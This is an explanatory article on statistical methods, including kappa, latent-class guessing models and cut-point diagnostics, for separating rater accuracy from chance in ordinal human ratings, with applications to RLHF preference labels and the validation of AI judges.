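# Separating rater accuracy from random guessing in ordinal human judgements, and what it means for human feedback labels

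## Ordinal ratings, agreement and human feedback labels

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the text those systems write, and use the judgements to help train new models and grade finished ones. People who judge the same text often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from the text and some from the raters. Some ratings are nearly arbitrary because the rater was tired or had no opinion. With enough ratings of the same texts, a statistician can try to estimate how much of the rating is arbitrary, even when the correct ratings are unknown.

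Suppose that four people score five chatbot responses from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The numbers are invented.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

It is hard to tell which of these twenty scores carry information about the response. Response A looks good and B looks bad, but four people picking scores at random would all land within one point of each other about one time in ten, so a single row is weak evidence. On C, rater 4 may have clicked carelessly, or may be the only one who noticed an invented citation. The scores for D could be four guesses, or four honest opinions of a political joke. All four raters gave E a 3, but someone who had not read the response might also choose 3.

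An *item* is the thing people judge, here one response, and a *rating* is one rater's judgement of one item. The scale is *ordinal*, meaning that its categories have an order but the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5. The *true class* of an item is the unobserved category that a statistical model assigns to it. This may match a fact if the item is an arithmetic sum, but for a poem it may only be the category that best accounts for the ratings.

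A *latent-class model* assumes that each item belongs to an unobserved class. Its parameters are the share of items in each class and the probability of each rating within each class. Suppose 60% of responses are good, and each rater calls a good response good 90% of the time and a bad one good 20% of the time. If two raters judge independently within each class (conditional independence), both will say "good" on 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2², or about 50% of items. Both will say "bad" on about 26%, and they will disagree on about 24%. An analyst starts with observed frequencies like these and infers shares and probabilities that could have produced them.

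### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

Raters *agree* when they give an item the same rating. Ratings are *reliable* when the same person gives the same answer when asked again. Ratings are *accurate* when they match the true class, and in the strict sense accuracy excludes lucky guesses.

The meaning of "reliability" varies between fields. In health and education research, it often means how well scores distinguish between subjects, as in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* and *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings*. By that definition, raters can agree closely on a batch of nearly identical responses and still have low reliability, because the responses barely differ. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between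 items. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored AI answers about spinal surgery. The intraclass correlation for a single rater's scores ranged from 0.15 for relevance to 0.52 for overall quality. Averaging the three raters' scores raised those figures to 0.35 and 0.77.

Few projects ask the same person to judge the same item twice, so there is less evidence on how consistent raters are with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few to establish how stable such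 judgements are in general. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report an extreme case in which one rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They drew it from 44 cases selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it does not show how common the problem is.

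Raters can agree with each other and repeat their own ratings, yet still be wrong. For example, if a response states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, three raters who share that misconception might each give it 5 for correctness, and give it 5 again a week later. A latent-class model would not correct the error, because it infers the true class from the ratings and would therefore classify the response as good.

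Automated raters can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small language models correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score. The human average can also be wrong, so the gap does not prove that the models erred, but it means their agreement with each other cannot be used as evidence that they rate as people do.

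### Chance agreement and kappa

*Observed agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating, and it can be high for poor reasons. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* has the example of two people who must say whether an image contains a guitar. Neither looks at it. Each rolls a die and answers yes on a six, and they agree 72% of the time. If each rolls two dice and answers yes only on a double six, they agree about 95% of the time. (The post prints 85%, but 35/36 squared plus 1/36 squared is 0.946.)

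*Chance agreement* is the agreement to expect from two raters who keep their own totals, saying "good" as often as they in fact did, but pay no attention to the items. The psychologist Jacob Cohen built it into a coefficient in 1960. With O for observed agreement and E for chance agreement,

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

*Kappa* is 1 when raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose two raters sort 100 responses into good and not good:

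| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater 1: not good | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 responses, so O = 0.80. Each says "good" 70% of the time, so by chance they would both say "good" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the responses and both say "not good" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, giving E = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52, so the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

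Correcting for chance agreement can produce odd-looking results when nearly every item falls in one category. Two raters in *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgements but had a kappa of zero. With a single disagreement, kappa is zero only if one rater gave the same answer all 200 times, which makes observed and chance agreement equal. On another question, both raters answered yes for all 400 items, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

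On ordinal scales, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as serious as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts disagreements by size, most often by the square of the distance, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge using a five-level scale exactly matched the pooled score of five experts on only 66.7% of examples, yet the weighted kappa was 0.84 because almost all the misses were by one level. Squaring the distance also assumes that the categories are equally spaced, which may not be true of an ordinal scale. Researchers disagree about whether any such coefficient can stand in for accuracy.

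### How human labels enter AI development

Many human judgements are used to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on prompts paired with good answers. They then show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person judged better as a *preference label*. They use these labels to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the version they started with. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

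The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing, because only the differences matter. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

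In the Bradley-Terry model, raters disagree only because the two responses are close in quality. If 73 of 100 raters choose y₁, the best-fitting scores put the responses one point apart, which implies that they are fairly close. But the same count would arise if y₁ were plainly better, 46 attentive raters all chose it, and the other 54 tossed a coin. Some researchers therefore multiply the score difference by a number β for each rater, with β = 0 for a person who always tosses a coin. Liu and colleagues consider one number per person too restrictive, because a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

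Many projects ask how strong a preference is, which makes the label ordinal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has over 40,000 comparisons, rated on a six-step scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no neutral midpoint. Other projects collect a separate score for each response. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers do not always keep the finer steps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted its model to 291 clear preferences, each reduced to one side or the other, after the "slightly better" judgements proved inconsistent when repeated.

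Developers can do without human feedback labels where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues give writing an engaging story as an example of a task that needs them.

Human ratings are also the standard for evaluation. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, and they justify the automated judge by its agreement with people. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored ten decision scenarios on four 1-to-5 scales to check the AI judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests judges on 6,858 pairs of websites and treats a single click, the vote of the user who requested the site, as ground truth.

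The value of such a check depends on the human ratings it uses. An automated judge can match the average of several raters better than the raters match one another, because averaging removes some of their random error. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an automated scorer with such an average but treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling, which is too strict. The value of the check also depends on who the raters are. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested three AI judges on comparisons that both crowdworkers and subject experts had labelled. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

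### How many people rate each item

Human feedback datasets often have only one rating per item, so agreement between raters cannot be computed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that HH, an early RLHF dataset with 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM, with 27,172, each have a single rater per prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four labels for every comparison but used only one, chosen at random, for training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

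They thinned out MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each with labels from two crowdworkers and two experts. Wang and colleagues required three to five raters per comparison. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three people judged each pair of research reports and the majority decided. Larger panels exist but cover less data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, which has ten or more raters on 2,582 prompts, within a collection of some 233,000 comparisons. Image datasets can have more raters per comparison. *HPSv3* (2025) reports 9 to 19 for each pair of pictures in its main dataset.

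Having several raters per item helps an analyst only if the dataset keeps their separate ratings. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the dataset by Wang and colleagues, because its publishers had released combined scores without identifying the raters. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most on each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely, so their weighted kappa of 0.89 partly reflects this selection.

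### Four accounts of disagreement

In the simplest account, a rater either recognises the true class or picks a category at random. A second view is that nobody needs to model guessing, because users can already judge from a coefficient such as kappa how far to trust the ratings. A third is that errors follow patterns, since raters have their own leanings, some items are harder than others, and different raters make the same mistakes. A fourth is that many items have no single correct rating. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

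## The view that each rating is either known or guessed

Psychiatrists who see the same patients agree readily on some diagnoses and disagree on others. Grove and colleagues offered an explanation in 1981, which Moss (2023) calls the "textbook case argument" in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*. Some patients fit the description of a disorder so well that any competent clinician will recognise it. Clinicians have to guess about the others, and their guesses will sometimes match by luck. The aim is therefore to estimate the share of textbook cases, where clinicians agree because they know the diagnosis.

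Kilem Gwet, whose handbook on agreement is on the AgreeStat site, likewise separates raters who agree "for cause" from raters who agree "by pure chance". A *guessing model* expresses this distinction as a formula, treating every rating as either accurate or a random draw. Nobody can tell from a single rating which it is, and Schuster (2012), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales*, points out that sometimes even the rater cannot.

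### The case for modelling the guesses

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa's formula is faulty or correctly measures something unusual when it gives odd results. Schuster attributes the dispute to the lack of an accepted definition of reliability, and defines reliability as the probability that a rater recognises an item's true class. An accuracy of 0.6 then means that raters recognise the class six times in ten, a more direct interpretation than kappa allows. Such a model also has explicit assumptions, so a researcher can reject it where they do not fit. Because the model describes how ratings are produced, an analyst can simulate raters of known accuracy and check whether an estimation method recovers that accuracy.

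The difficult part is modelling how people guess. Maxwell's 1977 model, the oldest that Moss describes, has two raters and two categories. In one version guesses follow the overall proportions of the ratings, and in the other both categories are equally likely. Perreault and Leigh (1989) allowed any number of categories, each equally likely to be guessed. Aickin (1990) let the two raters guess differently from each other, but assumed that the mix of true classes was tied to their guesses, which Moss finds neither justified nor necessary. Gwet (2008) derived a coefficient called AC1 from a similar model, and van Oest (2019) returned to guesses that follow the overall proportions.

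Schuster objects to both of the usual rules for how raters guess. It is implausible that they guess every category equally often if the scale has categories they hardly ever choose. The overall proportions of ratings are a poor guide to guessing because they include ratings made from knowledge. If 90% of responses are good and raters recognise most of them, "good" will dominate the totals whatever raters guess when they are unsure. Schuster therefore assumes only that some guessing distribution exists, the same for all raters and items, and estimates it from the ratings together with the model's other parameters.

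### Building the two-category model

Suppose several people sort chatbot responses into good (1) and not good (0). A share t of the responses are truly good. A rater recognises the true class of a response with probability a, and otherwise guesses, saying 1 with probability p. A good response can earn a 1 from recognition or from a guess, but a bad one can earn it only from a guess:

P(1 on a class-1 item) = a + (1 − a)p

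P(1 on a class-0 item) = (1 − a)p

Call these two probabilities s and f. If N raters judge independently, with the same a and p, the number of 1s that a good response receives follows a *binomial distribution*, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s. For a bad response the coin lands heads with probability f. Nobody knows which responses are good, so the analyst sees a mixture of the two distributions:

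P(k ones) = C(N, k) × [t sᵏ(1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵏ + (1 − t) fᵏ(1 − f)ᴺ⁻ᵏ]

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N raters say 1.

For example, with three raters and t = 0.3, a = 0.6 and p = 0.5, each rater gives a good response a 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a bad response a 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| Number of 1s | Probability if good | Probability if not good | Share of all responses | Chance that the response is good |
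|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.361 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.182 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.159 | 0.96 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Good responses that get two 1s make up 0.3 × 0.384 = 0.115 of all responses, and 0.182 of all responses get two 1s, so a response with two 1s is good with probability 0.115 / 0.182 = 0.63. A two-to-one majority for "good" is wrong more than a third of the time, compared with a tenth of the time for "not good". The raters are equally accurate on both kinds of response, but good responses are rarer, so a narrow vote for "good" is more likely to be wrong.

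### The same model in other terms

Medical statisticians describe a two-category test by its *sensitivity*, the probability of a 1 on a class-1 item, and its *specificity*, the probability of a 0 on a class-0 item. In the guessing model sensitivity is a + (1 − a)p and specificity is 1 − (1 − a)p, so

sensitivity + specificity − 1 = a

In the example, a = 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The sensitivity and specificity also determine how raters guess, since p = (1 − specificity) / (1 − a). The guessing model is therefore the ordinary latent-class model with two classes and interchangeable raters, written with different parameters. It excludes only raters whose sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, who would do worse than random.

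The equivalence means that any method for fitting latent-class models can be used, but it also weakens the claim that the model measures guessing. A rater who studies each response carefully but misjudges one in five will produce the same ratings, on average, as one who knows the correct rating for 60% of responses and tosses a coin for the rest. We cannot distinguish these two raters from counts of 1s and 0s. Calling 40% of the ratings random is therefore another way of stating a 20% error rate, and an employer who wants to know whether raters were careless needs other evidence.

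Accuracy in this sense is also lower than the share of ratings that are correct, because some guesses are lucky:

share correct = a + (1 − a)[tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)]

In the example, the share correct is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The share correct can exceed accuracy by much more than this. Suppose 90% of responses are good, and raters who never read them say "good" 90% of the time. Their accuracy is zero, but they are correct on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses, slightly more than the raters who know the answer 60% of the time. A company that checks its raters against an answer key measures the share correct, and needs to know how common each answer is before it can infer anything about accuracy.

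### Estimating the parameters

With two categories and three raters, Schuster derives a formula for accuracy that needs no answer key. Let m₁ be the share of ratings that are 1, m₂ the probability that two raters both say 1, and m₃ the probability that all three do. Then compute

D = m₂ − m₁²

B = (m₃ − m₁³) / D − 3m₁

a = √(4D + B²)

D measures how much more often two raters both say 1 than they would if they paid no attention to the items. Under the model, D = a²t(1 − t) and B = a(1 − 2t), so 4D + B² = a²[4t(1 − t) + (1 − 2t)²] = a². In the worked example, m₁ = 0.38, m₂ = 0.22 and m₃ = 0.1592, which give D = 0.0756, B = 0.24 and a = √0.36 = 0.6. The other two parameters are t = (1 − B/a) / 2 = 0.3 and p = (m₁ − at) / (1 − a) = 0.5. Two raters would not be enough, because several sets of parameters would fit equally well.

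In practice, the formula is unreliable when raters are not very accurate, because D is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies sampling error. Schuster uses the result only as a starting point, then searches for the parameters that minimize the squared differences between the predicted and observed frequencies.

A more common method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable. Suppose 1,000 responses have three ratings each, and 361 responses received no 1s, 298 received one, 182 received two and 159 received three. For any proposed t, a and p, the analyst takes the logarithm of each predicted probability from the mixture formula, multiplies it by the matching count and adds the four results. A computer then searches for the parameters that give the largest total.

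The *expectation-maximisation* algorithm does this search by alternating between estimating each response's chance of being good and estimating the parameters. Suppose it starts from a poor guess, say t = 0.5, a = 0.4 and p = 0.5. Responses with zero, one, two and three 1s then have chances of 0.07, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.93 of being good. The algorithm next counts a response with two 1s as 0.7 of a good response and 0.3 of a bad one, and does the same for the others. This gives about 391 good responses. Raters gave 1s to the good responses 67% of the time and to the bad ones 19% of the time, so the new estimates are t = 0.39 and a = 0.67 − 0.19 = 0.48. Another round raises a to 0.53, and further rounds bring the estimates to about t = 0.3, a = 0.6 and p = 0.5.

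Bayesian fitting starts instead from a *prior*, a distribution based on which parameter values seem plausible before anyone looks at the ratings. A computer then draws thousands of parameter sets in proportion to how well each fits the prior and the data. If 95% of the draws for *a* lie between 0.52 and 0.68, that range shows the remaining uncertainty. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) presents rater, a free R package for this kind of fitting that estimates both each item's class and each rater's accuracy.

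Schuster ran simulations to see how much data the estimates need, generating 1,000 sets of ratings for each setting. With three categories, five raters, 100 items and a true accuracy of 0.85, 98% of his estimates fell within about 0.054 of the truth. With only 20 items, the margin grew to 0.115. With 100 items, it was 0.07 for three raters and 0.03 for fifteen. The margin was largest, at 0.22, when 95 of the 100 items belonged to one category, because only five items were left to show whether raters could tell the categories apart. His simulated raters followed the model exactly, so these margins cover only sampling error. If real raters break the model's assumptions, the estimate could be further off, and collecting more data would not correct it.

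An analyst who wants to know only whether ratings differ from random ones does not need the known-or-guessed model. Eubanks (2017), in *(Re)Visualizing Rater Agreement*, compares the whole set of ratings with what random raters would produce if they used the categories in the same overall proportions. For each pair of categories, he draws every item as a line whose height represents its ratings in one category and whose width represents its ratings in the other. He joins the lines end to end, steepest first, to form a curve that is longer when raters agree more. He scales it so that perfect agreement gives a length of 1. Two raters who toss coins produce a length of about 0.85. If they agree on 80 of 100 items, split evenly between the categories, the length is about 0.94, which is 60% of the way from the random length to the perfect one.

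Eubanks compares points on the scale in pairs, so he can test whether raters distinguish a 1 from a 2 as well as they distinguish a 1 from a 3. A single figure for the whole scale would hide any difference. He applied the method to wine judging and to instructors' ratings of student writing. If guesses are coin tosses and each rater recognises items independently, the same 80 agreements imply an accuracy of about 0.77, so his 60% understates the share of ratings that came from knowledge.

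### When raters or classes differ

Analysts can treat raters as interchangeable for convenience, but if the dataset records who gave each rating, they can instead estimate a separate accuracy and guessing habit for each rater. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) recommends using models that estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, rather than agreement statistics, because the models give a more detailed picture and their results can be used to train the raters. Its example is American baseball umpires, who became much more accurate and consistent after extensive feedback from a machine that tracks the ball.

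Giving each rater a separate accuracy also changes how to combine their votes. Suppose an expert has an accuracy of 0.9 and two casual raters have 0.3 each, all three toss a coin when they don't know the answer, and 30% of responses are good. The expert calls a response good and the other two call it bad. A majority vote would label it bad, but under the model it is good with probability 0.70, because the casual raters are each wrong 35% of the time and the expert only 5%. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, gives similar formulas for combining opinions, which classify cases more accurately than majority or unanimous voting.

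Accuracy may also depend on the class. Moss notes that Down syndrome is easier to diagnose than ADHD, so a single accuracy for both would be wrong for any clinician. With two categories, however, an analyst cannot estimate a separate accuracy for each class from the ratings alone. The worked example has an accuracy of 0.6 on both classes and p = 0.5. Suppose instead that raters never recognise a good response, recognise 75% of the bad ones, and say "good" in 80% of their guesses. Good responses still get a 1 with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the expected data are identical in both cases, with any number of raters. An analyst would need another source of information about how people guess.

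Schuster prefers to keep a single accuracy for all categories and to choose categories that are about equally easy to recognise. For scales with three or more categories, he also suggests checking the model by merging two of them, such as "good" and "acceptable", and fitting it again. Raters who knew the original category still know the merged one, and the probabilities of guessing the two categories add together, so the estimated accuracy should stay the same. If it changes by more than sampling error can explain, the model's assumptions are wrong. Splitting an ordinal scale at a cut-point merges categories in the same way.

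### Whether raters know the same items

In the worked example each rater recognises a response independently of the others, so one may recognise it while another has to guess. Grove's textbook cases work differently: everyone recognises them, and everyone guesses on the rest. Moss covers both with a general model in which the probability of knowing can vary between raters and between items. For rater r and an item whose true class is x*,

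P(rating = x) = sᵣ × [1 if x = x*, otherwise 0] + (1 − sᵣ) × qᵣ(x)

where sᵣ is the probability that the rater knows the class and qᵣ(x) is the probability that this rater's guess is x. Moss then defines the *knowledge coefficient* as the probability that two raters, picked at random, agree on an item because both know it.

If each rater independently recognises 60% of responses, the coefficient is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If all raters recognise the same 60%, the textbook cases, it is 0.6. The share correct is 0.8 either way. With t = 0.3 and p = 0.5, three raters all agree on 52% of responses in the first case and 70% in the second. Fitting the independent model to ratings of the second kind would put accuracy at 0.75 instead of 0.60, because shared knowledge raises agreement, as greater knowledge would.

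Moss proves that some familiar coefficients equal the knowledge coefficient under particular conditions. The simplest case is when guesses fall evenly across C categories. Two raters who both know the answer always agree, and any other pair agrees one time in C, so observed agreement O is enough to work out the rest:

knowledge coefficient = (O − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. With two categories, an observed agreement of 0.68 gives 0.36 and 0.80 gives 0.60, matching the two versions of the example. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* also models ratings as accuracy plus random error, and finds that observed agreement depends only on accuracy and the number of categories. Perreault and Leigh estimate accuracy by taking the square root of the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. This estimate is correct if raters know items independently (√0.36 =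 0.6) but too high if they all know the same ones (√0.60 = 0.77). Kappa equals the knowledge coefficient if all raters guess in the proportions of the true classes.

In one of Moss's examples, four raters sorted 50 breast cancer biopsies into five categories. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.70, and Cohen's kappa was 0.57. A coefficient of 0.60 would imply an accuracy of about 0.78 if the four raters were equally skilled and knew cases independently of one another, but only 0.60 if each biopsy were either known by all four or guessed by all four.

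Real guesses are unlikely to be spread exactly evenly, so Moss simulated raters whose guesses were uneven. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient missed the true knowledge coefficient by less than 0.04 on average in every setting, while kappa missed by more than 0.3 in some settings where the true classes were very unequal in size. The test somewhat favoured the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, because the simulated raters knew the answer 82% of the time on average and so guessed little. Even so, its 95% confidence intervals sometimes contained the true value far less often than they should have, and in the worst case only 58% of the time. Moss expects that fitting the whole model by maximum likelihood would probably fix this.

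A harder problem is that knowledge comes in degrees. Moss gives the example of a clinician who is 70% sure of one diagnosis and 20% sure of another. The model has to treat this clinician as either knowing or guessing. Moss also limits the model to questions with a definitely true answer, such as diagnoses, and excludes film reviews. Schuster is less strict and uses the word "true" without any philosophical commitment, but he admits that raters can often rule out some categories while hesitating between the others. Letting the guessing distribution vary from item to item could account for this, but he argues that it would make the model useless. The analyst could then set each item's guessing distribution equal to the ratings it received, and explain any data, including perfect agreement, with an accuracy of zero.

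## Applying the guessing model to ordinal scales with cut-points

People usually score chatbot responses on scales of five or more points, but the worked examples so far have only two categories. An analyst can apply the two-category model to a longer scale by picking a *cut-point*, a boundary between adjacent categories, and recording only whether each rating is above it. A K-point scale has K − 1 cut-points, so a five-point scale has four. Each cut-point takes the number of the category just below it, so cut-point 3 lies between categories 3 and 4.

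At each cut, the analyst recodes ratings above it as 1 and the rest as 0, counts the 1s for each item, and fits the two-category model to the counts. At cut 3, for example, ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 1 become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The fit gives the share t of items whose true class is above the cut, the probability p that a random rating falls above it, and the accuracy a. For one kind of rater, a should be the same at all four cuts.

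### Why accuracy can be the same at every cut

Suppose that a rater recognises an item's true category with probability a, whatever the category is, and otherwise picks category k with a fixed probability qₖ. Write πₖ for the share of items whose true category is k. At cut c, t and p are the sums of the shares and of the guessing probabilities above the cut:

t = πc₊₁ + … + πK

p = qc₊₁ + … + qK

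An item above the cut therefore gets a 1 with probability a + (1 − a)p, and any other item gets a 1 with probability (1 − a)p, as in the two-category model. The value of a is the same whichever cut the analyst chooses.

The model also needs conditional independence, which merging categories often violates. Merging 4s and 5s above cut 3 preserves it here because both have exactly the same probability of being placed above the cut. If 5s were easier to place there, one rater's answer would be evidence about whether an item was a 4 or a 5, and so about the next rater's answer. Categories on the same side of a cut always have equal probabilities, so the two-category model holds exactly at every cut. Raising the cut drops one category from each sum, so t and p fall while a stays the same.

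This argument does not depend on the order of the categories, so it works equally well if we separate 3s from all other scores, or odd scores from even ones.

### A five-point example

Suppose a = 0.6, raters guess all five categories equally often, and the true shares of categories 1 to 5 are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15.

| | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
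| p | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a 1 if the item is above the cut | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Probability of a 1 if it is not | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy (the difference) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share correct | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Kappa between two raters | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

An analyst who has only the ratings can recover these values with Schuster's three-rater formula. At cut 4, a single rating is a 1 with probability 0.17, two raters both give a 1 with probability 0.0748, and all three do with probability 0.0476. These probabilities give D = 0.0459 and B = 0.42, so a = √(4 × 0.0459 + 0.42²) = 0.6.

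Together, the estimates for the separate cuts also describe the whole scale. As the cut rises, t falls from 1 to 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.15 and finally 0, and the drops between these values are the five true shares. The value of p falls by 0.2 each time, which shows that guesses are uniform.

These raters are equally accurate at every cut-point, but the share correct is highest at the two ends of the scale and kappa is highest in the middle. Both patterns come from t and p. Someone who looked only at the share correct might wrongly conclude that the raters are especially good at spotting very bad and very good responses.

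### When raters miss by one category

The proof requires guesses to be independent of the item. Real mistakes on a scale tend to fall closer to the correct category than such guesses would. Eubanks expects raters on any ordinal scale to distinguish poor from good more reliably than average from good, because the judgement is easier. Miller (2011), in *A latent class method for the selection of prototypes using expert ratings*, which concerns doctors grading chest X-rays, likewise expects more misclassification when many items lie close to a boundary between categories.

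Suppose that raters never pick at random. They give the true category 60% of the time, one category too high 20% of the time and one too low 20% of the time. If a miss would take them off the end of the scale, they give the end category instead, so they get 80% of 1s and 5s right. The true shares are as before. An item in the category just above a cut is then rated above the cut with probability 0.8, and an item in the category just below it with probability 0.2. Items further from the cut are always rated on the correct side.

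This breaks conditional independence. At cut 3, raters wrongly place 10% of the lower items above the cut. But if one rater has done so, the item must be a 3, and the next rater has a 20% chance of making the same mistake. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a post on the forum for the statistical software Stan, warns more generally that raters make correlated mistakes because some items are harder than others, so a model that assumes independence will be too confident about each item's class.

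With three of these raters, Schuster's formula gives accuracies of 0.71, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.71 at the four cuts. The raters never guessed, so these values don't measure the share of ratings that came from knowledge rather than guessing. They also aren't good estimates of how well the raters separate items above the cut from items below it. That separation, calculated from the true classes as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, only varies between 0.74 and 0.78, so the failure of independence exaggerates the differences between cuts.

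With three interchangeable raters, the shares of items with zero, one, two and three 1s must add up to one, so only three of the four shares can vary freely, and the model has three parameters to match them. In this example it fits perfectly at every cut, even though its assumptions are false. With three raters, the only warning sign is that the value of *a* changes from one cut to the next. With more raters, an analyst can also check the fit at a single cut.

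### Plotting accuracy against the cut-point

A simple diagnostic is therefore to plot the estimate of a at each cut, with an interval for sampling error. If raters either know the category or draw from a fixed distribution, the points should lie along a horizontal line. The table below shows the formula's values for five invented groups of three raters, with the same true shares as before and enough items to make sampling error negligible.

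| How the raters behave | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each recognises 60% of items independently and guesses evenly on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| They miss by at most one category | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| They recognise 80% of 1s and 5s but 50% of other items, and guess evenly on the rest | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| They all recognise the same 60% of items and guess evenly on the rest | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
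| They miss by at most one category, and get 90% of 1s and 5s right | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

A clear arch or dip is good evidence against the simple model, and its shape suggests where to look for the cause. In these examples, near misses lower the estimates at the ends of the scale, and easily recognised extremes raise them. The shape also depends on the true shares, so an arch does not prove that near misses are the cause. Raters who disagree about where one category ends and the next begins could also make *a* vary.

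A flat line is weaker evidence. The raters in the fourth row know 60% of the items, as in Grove's textbook cases, but the estimates are all close to 0.8. In a dataset of a hundred items, sampling error could easily hide the small differences between them, and the analyst would report an accuracy about 0.2 too high. The last row is a worse case, because those raters never guess, yet their four estimates differ by less than 0.02. Near misses lower the estimates at the ends of the scale, the easier extremes raise them, and the two effects almost cancel. Even the estimates of p look reasonable, falling from 0.84 to 0.22 as a real guessing distribution would.

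Two further checks would show that the raters in the last row do not fit the guessing model. The constant-accuracy result holds for any grouping of categories, so the analyst can recode the ratings as 3 or not 3 and fit the model again. The estimated accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.47, but it should stay the same under the guessing model. The analyst can also count how often one rater gives an item a 1 and another gives it a 5. The fitted guessing model predicts this for about 2% of pairs, but it never happens with these raters.

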